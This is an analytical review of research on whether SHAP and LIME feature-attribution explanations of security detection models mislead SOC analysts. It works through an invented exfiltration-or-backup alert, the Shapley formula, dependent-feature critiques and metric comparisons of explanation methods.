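# Do simplified explanations of detection models mislead security analysts, and what would context-aware explanations require?

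## Security alerts, analysts and feature attributions

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles their security alerts. Many of those alerts come from detection models, which are trained to score files, network traffic or other events as malicious or benign. Analysts can do little with a score alone, so many tools add an explanation, often a short ranked list of the features that most influenced the score. A feature is a measured property of the event, such as the number of bytes sent. Researchers disagree about whether such lists help analysts or mislead them about why an alert fired, and about what a better explanation would contain.

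### How an alert reaches an analyst

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a security operations center (SOC) as a combination of people, processes and technologies. A SOC typically has two to ten people. Much of the process is set out in playbooks, which are written instructions on how to handle a given kind of alarm and whom to call. The central technology is the SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers records from firewalls, servers and laptops into one searchable place. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) traces an alert's path through these parts. Sensors on the network and on individual machines raise the alert, the SIEM collects it and relates it to others, and if it isn't filtered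 out, it goes into an analyst's queue.

Most security operations centers (SOCs) sort their analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 does triage, the first decision on an alert. Tier 2 responds to incidents, and Tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats that no tool has flagged. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) follows one case through all three tiers: an outside address fails twice to log in to a company network, succeeds thirty seconds later, and then moves 50 megabytes to an internal machine. Tier 1 decides whether this is a user who mistyped a password or something worse. Tier 2 checks whether the address belongs to a known attack campaign and whether other machines show the same traffic. Tier 3 does a forensic examination of the receiving machine and rewrites the detection rules. Not every alert goes through all three tiers. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model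 of SOC work, assigns most low-severity alerts to Tier 1 alone and most of the effort on high-severity ones to Tiers 2 and 3.

At triage, an analyst closes the alert, investigates it or passes it on. A closed alert may never get a second look, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, so an attack closed at Tier 1 can continue. Escalating a harmless event takes up a senior colleague's time and adds to the overload. Many alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly and the pattern looks suspicious. Analysts need local knowledge to clear these alerts, because they have to recognise that the activity is legitimate in that organisation.

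Analysts make this decision under time pressure. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that an enterprise receives upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a team with 3,000 alerts a day would see one such alert roughly every three days. *SherAgent* (2026), which draws on data from a working SOC, reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert and that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remain after filtering. Two hundred of them at fifteen minutes each would take fifty working hours. These figures are rough because, as *From Hype to ROI* notes, there is no standard way to measure effort per alert.

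Analysts spend most of their time on an alert gathering information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports fieldwork in a university SOC, where a Tier 1 analyst looked up the reputation of an outside address, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, traced that machine's network address to a device, and traced the device to a person. Each step used a separate system, and the final judgment took a small fraction of the time.

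### One alert and ten features

Take an invented alert. At 02:10 a server sends 40 gigabytes to an address outside the company. The detector puts the probability that the transfer is malicious at 0.55, and its threshold for raising an alert is 0.50. The Tier 1 analyst sees neither number. Her screen shows the time, the name of the server, the label "malicious" and the statement that ten features caused the alert:

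1. bytes sent
2. hour of day
3. destination not seen in the past 30 days
4. ratio of bytes sent to bytes received
5. length of the session
6. transfer rate
7. country of the destination
8. connections to the destination today
9. destination port
10. program that opened the connection

The transfer could be an intruder copying files out or the nightly backup, which the storage team has just moved to a new provider. Every item on the list is consistent with both possibilities.

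The word "caused" is misleading because a feature attribution only gives each input feature a number for its share in the model's score. These numbers describe a statistical relationship between features and predictions, and do not establish what caused the event or what anyone intended. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states this limit for analysts who want to put such numbers into forensic reports. For example, "hour of day" may have raised the score without making the server send anything.

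Two methods produce most of the lists discussed here. Both are post-hoc, meaning they explain a finished model from outside, and local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a base value, the model's average score when none of this transfer's features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. The order matters when features interact or depend on one another. For example, the hour may change the score a lot if the size of the transfer is already known, but hardly at all if it isn't. SHAP therefore averages each feature's effect over every possible order, using weights from a formula in game theory. Each feature gets a positive or negative number, and the base value plus all these numbers equals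 the model's output. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) applies SHAP to a search for malicious circuits. In a typical result, one property of a circuit adds 0.12 to the probability and another subtracts 0.08.

Most models cannot run with blanks in their input, so SHAP needs substitute values for the features it has not yet revealed. Common versions of the method take these values from a set of reference examples, called the background data.

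LIME produces a similar list by a different method, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It makes many altered copies of one input by switching parts of it off at random, then runs the model on each copy to get a score. It fits a simple linear model to these scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily and limiting how many features the linear model may use. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For the server alert, LIME would generate thousands of slightly different transfers, measure how the changes affected the detector's score, and report the ten features that best account for the differences.

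The lists from the two methods can overlap only partly. In an illustration by Rastogi and colleagues that uses one log line about a failed login, LIME highlights the words "failed password", "invalid user" and "admin", while SHAP gives high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the address the attempt came from.

### Five simplifications

Nobody proposes showing a Tier 1 analyst everything. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that users can't be expected to understand a prediction if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if they can see every weight. But an explanation can be simplified in several ways, and the server screen uses five: it shortens the list, adds up effects that interact, hides the background data, and omits both the model's confidence and the context.

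The most visible simplification is shortening the list of attributions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for spotting bank accounts that move stolen money. The system computes 280 SHAP values for each customer and keeps the ten largest, which a language model turns into a paragraph for the analyst. The other 270 values are individually smaller, but together they may outweigh the ten, and some may push the model's score in the opposite direction.

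Adding up interacting effects is harder to notice because it happens inside the explanation method. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP both express an explanation as a sum with one term per feature. Suppose the detector has learned that a large transfer is suspicious only at night. Neither size nor hour then raises the score on its own, but the sum still divides their joint effect between them. The analyst sees two separate reasons for the alert and can't tell that it depended on the combination.

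The background data determine what counts as unusual. For the same transfer and detector, the hour, 02:10, gets a good deal of credit if the background is daytime traffic from office laptops, but little if it is traffic from other servers at night, when that hour is ordinary. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, make the general point that SHAP values are defined only after someone has chosen the features, the rule for missing ones and the background data. The server screen shows none of these choices.

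The ten names and the label also don't show how confident the model is. This alert's score of 0.55, against a threshold of 0.50, is close to even odds, but the same names and label could accompany a score of 0.99. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) display calibrated probabilities in bands and place everything from 0.45 to 0.55 in the band of highest uncertainty. They chose the cut-offs themselves, but a sensible scheme is unlikely to class this alert as confident.

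Context means facts outside the model's score that bear on the decision, such as what the server is for, who looks after it, whether a backup was due at two o'clock, whether there are other alerts for the same machine, and how much harm a mistake would do. One analyst told Rastogi and colleagues that a popular detection platform lacked the perspective of the organisation it was protecting. Unlike the other omissions, this one can remain even when an explanation describes the detector's computation perfectly. An explanation with all features, all interactions and the exact probability would include the backup schedule only if the schedule had been an input.

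### Three ways to be misled

An analyst reading the screen can form a false belief about the model, form a false belief about the event, or make a wrong decision. The server alert shows that any of these errors can occur without the others.

Suppose first that the transfer is the backup. The analyst sees "hour of day" near the top and concludes that the detector would not have flagged the transfer at noon. She is wrong, because this detector would have scored it above 0.50 at any hour. She then checks the change calendar, finds the move to the new provider and correctly closes the alert, despite her mistake about the detector.

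Now suppose an intruder made the transfer. The analyst has worked with this detector for years and correctly reads the list as a weak signal that barely crossed the alert threshold. Her only mistake is to think the transfer is the backup, and she escalates it anyway because the playbook requires her to escalate any large transfer from a server that holds customer records.

An analyst can make a wrong decision without holding a false belief. In the intruder example, she might have an accurate view of everything she can know: the detector's output is uncertain, the destination is unexplained, and the odds of an attack are about even. She still closes the alert because forty others are waiting and she escalates only when she feels fairly certain. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulate a similar habit, escalating only at scores of 0.7 or more. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as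 they assume, the right threshold for a calibrated probability is 1 in 11, or about 0.09. The analyst should therefore have escalated at even odds, and her error was in her threshold rather than her beliefs.

A similar separation appears in practice. Moosmann and colleagues gave twelve analysts at one European SOC six cases from its own alarms and asked for a verdict and a reason. The verdict was correct in 83% of answers, but only 39% of the explanations gave the actual root cause. The study was small and limited to one centre, and it tested analysts' own explanations of alarms rather than feature lists. Even so, it suggests that experiments need to record beliefs as well as decisions, because most false beliefs would not show up in the decisions, and the decisions are needed to tell whether those beliefs did any harm.

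Terms from the research literature help to distinguish these outcomes. Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. The ten features are highly plausible because large night-time transfers to new addresses look like data theft, but they would be just as plausible if the detector had relied on something else. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for local faithfulness, which is agreement with the model's behaviour near the input in question. They warned that a short linear list may not achieve this where the model is strongly non-linear, and suggested estimating the agreement and showing it to the user.

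Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. The analyst would be over-relying on the model if the transfer were the backup and she escalated it because the screen showed it as malicious. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about fifty-five of every hundred alerts scored near 0.55 prove malicious. In a SOC where one alert in ten thousand is real, a calibrated score of 0.55 would be a very strong signal, so an analyst has good reason to check whether the model is calibrated. An analyst is also called calibrated if her trust in the model matches how reliable it is.

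Four views of the ten-feature list compete in the literature:

- Attributions misdescribe the detector, because the numbers depend on hidden choices about background data and missing features and can credit features that the model never used.
- Attributions help analysts once someone has checked them for faithfulness, because a person who knows the network can compare the model's reasons with her own knowledge and catch its mistakes.
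- Triage needs evidence about the event, such as logs, ownership and history that an analyst can verify, and an account of the model's computation does not supply it.
- Explanations should fit the analyst's role and task, since a Tier 1 analyst with a few minutes and a Tier 3 analyst rewriting a detection rule have different questions to answer.

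## The view that attributions misdescribe the detector

Some researchers think people are wrong to read a ranked list of features as a description of what the detector computed, because the numbers behind the list depend on choices the analyst never sees. Two papers from late 2026, one about malware files and the other about network traffic, make this argument for security, and both draw on a dispute about SHAP that goes back to 2019. The proofs in that dispute are sound, but the experiments are harder to interpret. How much of the criticism applies to a given alert depends on which version of SHAP produced the list.

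### The Shapley formula and the cut-off list

SHAP takes its formula from game theory, where the problem is to divide a group's winnings among players who joined one after another. Mohseni and colleagues give the value of feature i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the detector's expected score when only the features in S are known, so the right-hand bracket is what feature i adds when it arrives after S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, for example, a given feature comes first in a third of the orderings and last in another third, and it follows each one of the other two alone in a sixth.

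Critics of SHAP accept that the SHAP values and the base value add up to the model's output. But this holds only for the full set of values, which an analyst rarely gets.

Return to the server that sent 40 gigabytes at 02:10, and suppose that its detector consists of boosted decision trees, meaning many small trees whose outputs add up to a score. XGBoost and LightGBM are two popular programs for building such detectors. According to the documentation of the SHAP software, the values for both come by default in log-odds. Log-odds of zero mean even odds, and a value z corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here is one way the alert could have reached its score of 0.55:

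| | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Ten features on the screen | +2.4 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| All features not on the screen | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The ten listed features alone give a probability of 0.80. The features left off the list cancel half of what the ten contribute and bring the score down to just above the alert threshold. There could be forty of them, worth −0.03 each, all too small to make a list ranked by size. The analyst sees ten reasons to suspect the transfer and no sign that anything lowered the score.

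Every number in this example is correct, and the explanation misleads only because it leaves out the remaining features. An eleventh line reading "all other features: −1.2" would easily fix it. The problem matters mostly for alerts near the threshold, because if a transfer still scores 0.99 after all the subtractions, the visible features can't overstate the case by much. Neither of the 2026 papers measured how often real alerts look like this one.

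### Two ways to leave a feature out

The more serious objections concern the attribution values themselves. Computing v(S) requires choosing what to give the detector in place of the features outside S, and there are two main options.

Interventional SHAP keeps the known features and fills in the others from randomly chosen background records: v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z)], where f is the detector, x_S is the known values and Z is the values from the background. Conditional SHAP averages only over records that match the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

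Suppose the only known feature is that the server sent 40 gigabytes. The interventional version may combine this with a session length of two seconds, taken from a visit to a web page. The conditional version uses only session lengths that occur with 40-gigabyte transfers.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish interventional from conditional values. Interventional values measure how forcing a feature to its baseline value would change the prediction, while conditional values measure how observing the feature changes the expected prediction. The two coincide only when the features are independent, which is rare.

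Both versions have a known drawback. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the conditional version needs a further model of how the features relate to each other, while the interventional version feeds the detector inputs unlike its training data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) notes that conditional values are also highly sensitive to sparse data. This is a concern in security, where very few past records may resemble the one being explained.

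In practice, the choice often depends on a software setting. For tree-based detectors, the SHAP package by default uses the interventional rule if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it follows the branches of the trees and weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it.

### Four lemmas about dependent features

Mohseni and colleagues apply this dilemma to static malware detection, in which a detector scores a Windows program from its file without running it. The features come in groups, such as byte counts, byte entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look), text strings, headers and imported functions. These groups are strongly dependent on one another. For example, packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that its code is unreadable until it runs, changes the byte counts, entropy and strings together.

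Mohseni and colleagues prove a lemma about interventional SHAP. If two groups of features are statistically dependent, combining one group from the file under examination with the other from a random file produces mixtures that are not distributed like real files. This follows because mutual information, which measures dependence, is zero only when the joint distribution equals the product of the two groups' separate distributions. The lemma shows that the mixtures are unrepresentative, but not that they are files that could not exist, as Mohseni and colleagues go on to describe them. Two features can be strongly correlated while every combination of them still occurs occasionally, so showing that the mixtures are impossible requires a further argument.

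The remaining lemmas concern conditional SHAP, and they are more damaging where they apply.

Redundant features dilute the credit given to the feature the detector reads. Suppose m features all encode whether a file is packed, and the detector reads only one of them. Once any of the m features is known, the conditional average already reflects that fact, so the first one in an ordering gets all the credit and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first among the m in 1/m of the orderings, so each gets 1/m of the credit, including those the detector never reads.

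Suppose packing contributes 2.0 to the detector's score, split evenly across four features that encode it, so each gets 0.5. An unrelated feature that contributes 0.8 would then rank first, although packing contributed two and a half times as much. A list of the top three features would show the unrelated feature and two of the four packing features, and the analyst could not recover the 2.0 from it. Grouping the four packing features would restore the right order.

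A feature that the detector ignores can receive credit even if it doesn't exactly duplicate one the detector uses. Suppose the detector uses only feature B, and an ignored feature, R, tends to occur together with B. The detector's average score is 0.3 over all files and 0.7 over files that share this file's value of R. Adding R before B raises the expected score by 0.4, while adding R after B doesn't change it. R's credit is the average over both orderings, ½(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2. If the file's actual score is 0.9, which is 0.6 above average, R gets a third of the credit and B gets the remaining 0.4.

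The 0.7 in that calculation depends on the collection of files. Suppose that files with the same value of R average only 0.1 in next year's collection, while the overall average stays at 0.3. The credit for R becomes ½(0.1 − 0.3) = −0.1. R now seems to point away from malware instead of towards it, even though the detector and the file are the same.

The core of this argument predates its application to malware. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-feature example. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match, and the model returns the value of one of them. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. Conditional SHAP splits this into ¼ for each feature, while interventional SHAP gives ½ to the feature the model uses and zero to the other. Mohseni and colleagues add to this by arguing that malware features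 are dependent enough for the difference to matter.

### The duplicate-feature experiment

To support that case, they measured dependence in three public collections of features from Windows programs. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte counts, strings and byte entropy are correlated with one another, more strongly in BODMAS. In EMBER-2024 they found what they call synergy, meaning that headers, imports, digital signatures and the file's internal directories jointly carry information that they don't carry separately, up to about 0.20 bits for a pair of groups. Synergy supports their argument less than correlation does, because independent features can have it too. Two coin flips are independent, for example, but you need both to know whether they match. None of these measurements shows how the detectors score mixed-up files or how wrong the resulting attributions are.

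A second experiment, on EMBER-2018 only, tested dilution. Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of existing features and measured how much credit the originals lost. Under the dilution lemma, an original with one copy should lose half its credit. For a LightGBM detector with 20 original-copy pairs, the credit on the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%. The detector's accuracy did not change.

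This looks like a very close confirmation, but only if the detector stayed the same. Mohseni and colleagues write that they held it fixed, but their explanation of the results suggests otherwise. They write that extra copies "enter few or no splits", and they attribute the erratic results of a second detector, built with XGBoost, to "greedy split selection and tie-breaking among exact duplicates". Splits are the yes-or-no questions inside a decision tree, and the software chooses them during training. A tree trained before the copies existed cannot contain a split on a copy, so they very likely retrained the detectors after adding the copies.

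The amounts of credit also fit this reading. The copies received 2.262, which brings the total for the 20 pairs to 4.323, about 6% more than before. A retrained model would easily produce this increase, but it is weak evidence by itself because adding features can shift the total for a subset even in a fixed model.

If the trees were retrained, part of the shift is a real change in what the model uses. A retrained detector that splits on the original feature in some places and on the copy in others uses both, so an explanation that attributes its output to both describes it correctly. The dilution lemma covers a different case, in which the detector never uses the copy.

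The longer run of the experiment also fits retraining better than the lemma. Under the lemma, the loss of credit should approach 100% as copies of the same feature are added. Mohseni and colleagues added up to 100 copies per group of features, and the loss with LightGBM settled between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%. They suggest that the trees keep using only about two versions of a feature however many are available. That is plausible, and it would mean that the credit followed what the trees used. With XGBoost, the mean loss was 37.9% and the median 28.9%. Some groups lost more than 80% of their credit, and a few briefly gained.

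Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had seen the same mechanism in a cleaner setting when they compared two kinds of linear model on correlated gene data. Lasso tends to pick a single feature from a correlated group, while Elastic Net spreads its weights over the group. Interventional SHAP spread credit across the correlated features for the Elastic Net because that model had spread its weights across them.

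A better test would keep the original trees unchanged, add copies of features that the trees do not use, and compute conditional values for the enlarged table. The proof of dilution holds, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The experiment does show that when a vendor adds redundant features and retrains, the familiar items on an analyst's list may lose about half their weight while the detector remains just as accurate.

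### Network records that could not exist

The case that some queries are outright impossible is easier to make for network traffic, because protocols have rules. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, list four kinds:

- Values must lie in their permitted range, so a connection can't have a negative duration.
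- Some values must come in order. The largest packet in a connection is at least as long as the average packet, which is at least as long as the smallest.
- Some fields apply only to one protocol. Flags that belong to TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, must be zero in a record of any other protocol.
- Some fields follow from others by arithmetic. The range of packet lengths is the maximum minus the minimum.

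LIME alters features at random, and SHAP mixes features from different records. Either method can give the detector an impossible record, such as one whose average packet is longer than its longest packet. The detector still scores that record, and the explanation may depend on the score.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that an explanation can depend on how a detector responds to records that will never occur. If two detectors respond identically to every record that obeys the rules, an explanation method that queries only such records must return the same explanation for both. A method that also queries records that break the rules can return different explanations if one of those responses affects the result, even though no network traffic could tell the detectors apart.

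They then built versions of the usual methods that at least partly avoid such queries. The new version of LIME picks a protocol, draws the categorical features from training records with that protocol, adds random noise to the numerical features, and repairs any remaining rule violations. They ran twelve comparisons with standard LIME, using four public network traffic datasets and three kinds of detector (a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost).

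One measure was repeatability, the overlap between the top features when LIME explains the same record several times. In six of the twelve comparisons, standard LIME scored a perfect 1.0 while the protocol-aware version scored between 0.39 and 0.86 (mean 0.575). The perfect scores therefore depended on how LIME chose its altered records, and an analyst would have been wrong to treat the list's stability as a sign that it was true.

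In the other six comparisons, average repeatability rose from about 0.31 to about 0.58, so the protocol-aware version was not generally less stable. Its average repeatability was moderate and similar in both halves of the comparisons, whereas standard LIME's was perfect in one half and poor in the other.

It's less clear that the rule-breaking records caused the difference. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repair together, and they did not count how often standard LIME broke a rule. Their version also draws the protocol from the training data as a whole, so a TCP traffic record may get neighbours that use another protocol. This looser definition of "nearby" could lower repeatability by itself.

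They also measured faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked features with average values and checking whether larger attributions went with larger drops in the score. The correlation is positive if the explanation tracks the detector and negative if features with larger attributions tended to matter less. Its sign changed in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. In four of those five, it went from positive to negative, for example from 0.49 to −0.30 on one collection.

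Taken at face value, the result shows that the rule-abiding version is less faithful for neural networks. But the measure shares a flaw with the methods under test, since putting average values into a record can also break the rules, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. If standard LIME and the measure both rely on the detector's outputs for impossible records, they may agree for that reason. The result doesn't settle which version describes the detector better, but it does undermine any claim that LIME has passed a faithfulness check if the check isn't described.

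SHAP's average faithfulness changed less, going from 0.63 to 0.62 for the neural network, from 0.79 to 0.80 for the random forest, and from 0.58 to 0.71 for XGBoost. These results are only mildly reassuring, because for tree-based detectors the protocol-aware version changed the background data but made no repairs.

### When lists disagree

Different attribution methods often give dissimilar lists for the same alert, though one might expect similar lists if attributions described the detector well. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

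For intrusion detection, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of configurations on each of their four collections. The average overlap between top-five lists ranged from 0.168 to 0.322, or very roughly one or two shared features out of five. The disagreement may be less serious than it looks, because each configuration combines a detector with an explanation method. Many of the pairs therefore compare different detectors, which may well rely on different features. Comparing LIME and SHAP on the same neural network is more informative because it isolates the explanation method. Their rankings had a correlation of −0.137 on one collection, though this is a single selected example.

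Earlier work ran into the same difficulty. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, trained detectors on two collections of network traffic and examined which features ranked as most important. On one collection, from a 5G test network, the top two features for decision trees stayed the same whatever the random seed. On the other, they changed with the seed, the explanation method, and settings unrelated to attacks, such as how many examples the neural network processed at a time. Varying such settings changed the standard accuracy measures by no more than 0.1%.

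Correlated features made the attributions less reliable. In the two collections, 15 of 91 and 30 of 77 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature. When Subasi and colleagues removed these and retrained, several features no longer appeared at the top of the lists.

They also tried what they call cross-explanations, in which they trained a new decision tree on only the top three features according to one model or method. They counted a set of features as transferable if the new tree reached 0.95 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy that remains informative when one class of records is very rare. One of five sets passed on the 5G data, and four of eleven passed on the other dataset. They concluded that feature-based explanations have "no tangible practical value" for security experts.

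The results don't fully support this view. Every change of seed or setting produced a new detector, and two detectors can be equally accurate while relying on different features, particularly when many features are near-copies. When the detectors rely on different features, faithful explanations of them should differ too. The cross-explanations show that three features are often too few for a different model, but not that those features were unimportant to the original one. The study does establish that a feature list describes one trained model. An analyst who learns what her detector relies on may have to learn it again after the next update, and she shouldn't take the list as a description of the attack.

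Some disagreement also arises because "important" has more than one meaning. Subasi and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that scores risk as 0.9 if traffic exceeds a threshold, plus 0.1 times a measure of recent attacks. Either feature can correctly be called the more important one. Traffic has the larger weight, but a tiny change in it has no effect on the score except at the threshold, whereas a tiny change in recent attacks always changes the score.

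### The defenders' reply

The main defence of SHAP is similar. Chen and colleagues argue that the two treatments of missing features are each right for a different purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know about a particular model, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit someone who wants to know about the world that produced the data.

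They give examples of both. In one, they trained a linear model to predict deaths from four features and left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features in the model, while interventional SHAP gave it none. In another, they tested which ranking would help a rejected loan applicant most. Resetting the applicant's features to average values reduced the predicted risk of default much faster in the order given by interventional SHAP than in the order given by conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP did better at finding the genes behind a simulated drug response with a Lasso model, since a biologist wants to find every gene that carries the signal, whichever one the model picked.

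Like the loan applicant, an analyst asking why an alert fired wants to know about this detector. Interventional SHAP therefore seems to be the right choice, and the lemmas about dilution, unused features and reversed signs don't apply to it. Janzing and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so it makes sense to change some inputs and leave the others as they are.

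Some evidence also suggests that attributions pick out features that matter. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used average SHAP values from their protocol-aware version to discard 85.3% of the features, and the retrained detectors lost a median of 0.68 percentage points on F1, a common accuracy measure. This evidence is modest, because principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that doesn't use attributions, removed 80.6% with a loss of 0.69 points.

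The reply seems to succeed against the lemmas about conditional SHAP, because a security team can avoid those failures by supplying background data and checking one setting. It does less well against the objection about impossible records, which is aimed at interventional SHAP. Analysts only see records that can exist, and the proof by El-Mahmoud and colleagues implies that two detectors that behave identically on all such records can still have different lists. Testing a detector on impossible records is a legitimate way for an engineer who is debugging it to find out how it works.

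The word "interventional" can mislead in a related way. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the intervention changes the model's inputs, not the real quantities they represent. A large attribution for "hour of day" in the server alert reflects how the score changes when the software overwrites the hour in the record and leaves the known fields alone. It doesn't show how the detector would have scored the same backup at noon, when the network is busier and the transfer would have been slower.

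The defence also assumes that somebody has stated the question. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them in studies. The server screen shows only ten names under the word "caused". An analyst can form a false belief from that screen even if the SHAP values contain no error.

Neither of the 2026 papers tested analysts, so neither shows whether such beliefs do any harm. El-Mahmoud and colleagues write that questions of trust and decision quality require human evaluation. A credit of 0.2 for a feature the detector never used may do no harm if a Tier 1 analyst goes straight to the change calendar and finds the backup there, but it could do a good deal of harm if a Tier 3 analyst rewrites a detection rule around that feature.

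## The view that checked attributions help analysts

Supporters of attributions can accept most of these criticisms and still want them shown to analysts. They argue that an analyst who gets only a score has nothing to check, whereas an attribution tested against the detector shows her where to look. Their evidence comes mostly from formulas that score explanations, plus one small set of interviews with analysts. Attributions have also helped researchers catch detectors that had learned the wrong thing.

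### Something to check

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, compare machine-learning alerts with alerts from Suricata, a widely used program that matches traffic against hand-written rules called signatures. When a signature triggers an alert, the analyst can read the rule, and often the threat report or malware analysis behind it. A machine-learning detector without an explanation gives only a number for how far the traffic is from normal.

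If the server alert came with only a score of 0.55, the analyst would have to start from scratch. With "Destination not seen in the past 30 days", she can at least start by checking the address, which might lead her to the storage team's new provider. The same reasoning applies to explanations of a whole model. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* averages the size of SHAP values over all predictions so that analysts can compare the detector's general behaviour with what they know about attacks.

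This only works if the attributions describe the detector, so supporters propose measuring their quality before analysts see them.

### Scoring explanations at a university SOC

In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) did this with alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in Estonia. The alerts came from 60 days of Suricata monitoring in early 2022 and involved 4,401 of the university's machines. A clustering program grouped related alerts and marked each group as typical or an outlier. People labelled the groups important or irrelevant. The irrelevant ones included false alarms and routine scans for old vulnerabilities.

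Kalakoti and colleagues took 10,000 groups labeled important and 10,000 labeled irrelevant, and trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, on 16,000 of them. On the remaining 4,000, the model flagged 14 irrelevant groups as important and missed one important group.

They then explained 2,000 of these predictions with LIME, SHAP and two methods made for neural networks. Integrated gradients moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to its actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and traces the differences back to the features. Kalakoti and colleagues scored all four methods on four qualities:

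- **Faithfulness.** They replaced random sets of features with baseline values and correlated the drop in the model's output with the sum of those features' attributions. A perfect score is 1. They also added features in order of importance and checked whether the output rose steadily (monotonicity).
- **Robustness.** They looked for the largest change in the explanation among very similar alerts with the same predicted label.
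- **Complexity.** They computed the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs. A low value means that a few features get most of the credit.
- **Reliability.** TalTech's analysts named five features they consider decisive: the signature's identity, how often it fires per day, how common it is among related alerts, the group's overall similarity to others, and the outlier mark. Rank accuracy is the share of these five that appear among the explanation's top features. Mass accuracy is the share of total attribution that falls on them.

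| | Faithfulness (mean ± standard deviation) | Monotonicity | Largest change (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 ± 0.18 | 60% | 0.362 | 3.03 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| SHAP | 0.40 ± 0.29 | 64% | 0.025 | 2.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 ± 0.38 | 74% | 0.177 | 2.17 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 ± 0.27 | 78% | 0.001 | 2.26 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

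DeepLIFT did best on every measure except complexity, where integrated gradients did slightly better. If the complexity scores use natural logarithms, DeepLIFT's 2.26 is the entropy of an attribution spread evenly over about ten features, and LIME's 3.03 is the entropy of one spread evenly over about 21. A list of ten features would therefore probably omit a good part of a typical LIME explanation.

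The mass accuracy figures mean very little. DeepLIFT's had a standard deviation of 25, far too large for a share that should lie between 0 and 1, probably because the formula adds positive and negative attributions, which can cancel and leave a denominator close to zero. Even with 2,000 alerts, the standard error of the mean is about 0.57, far more than the gap between any two methods. Rank accuracy is more reliable. DeepLIFT's 0.68 means it included an average of about 3.4 of the analysts' five features, while SHAP included about 2.4.

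The faithfulness scores are more useful, but they are averages. With a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.27, some alerts had much less faithful explanations than others, and an analyst sees only the explanation for the alert she is reviewing.

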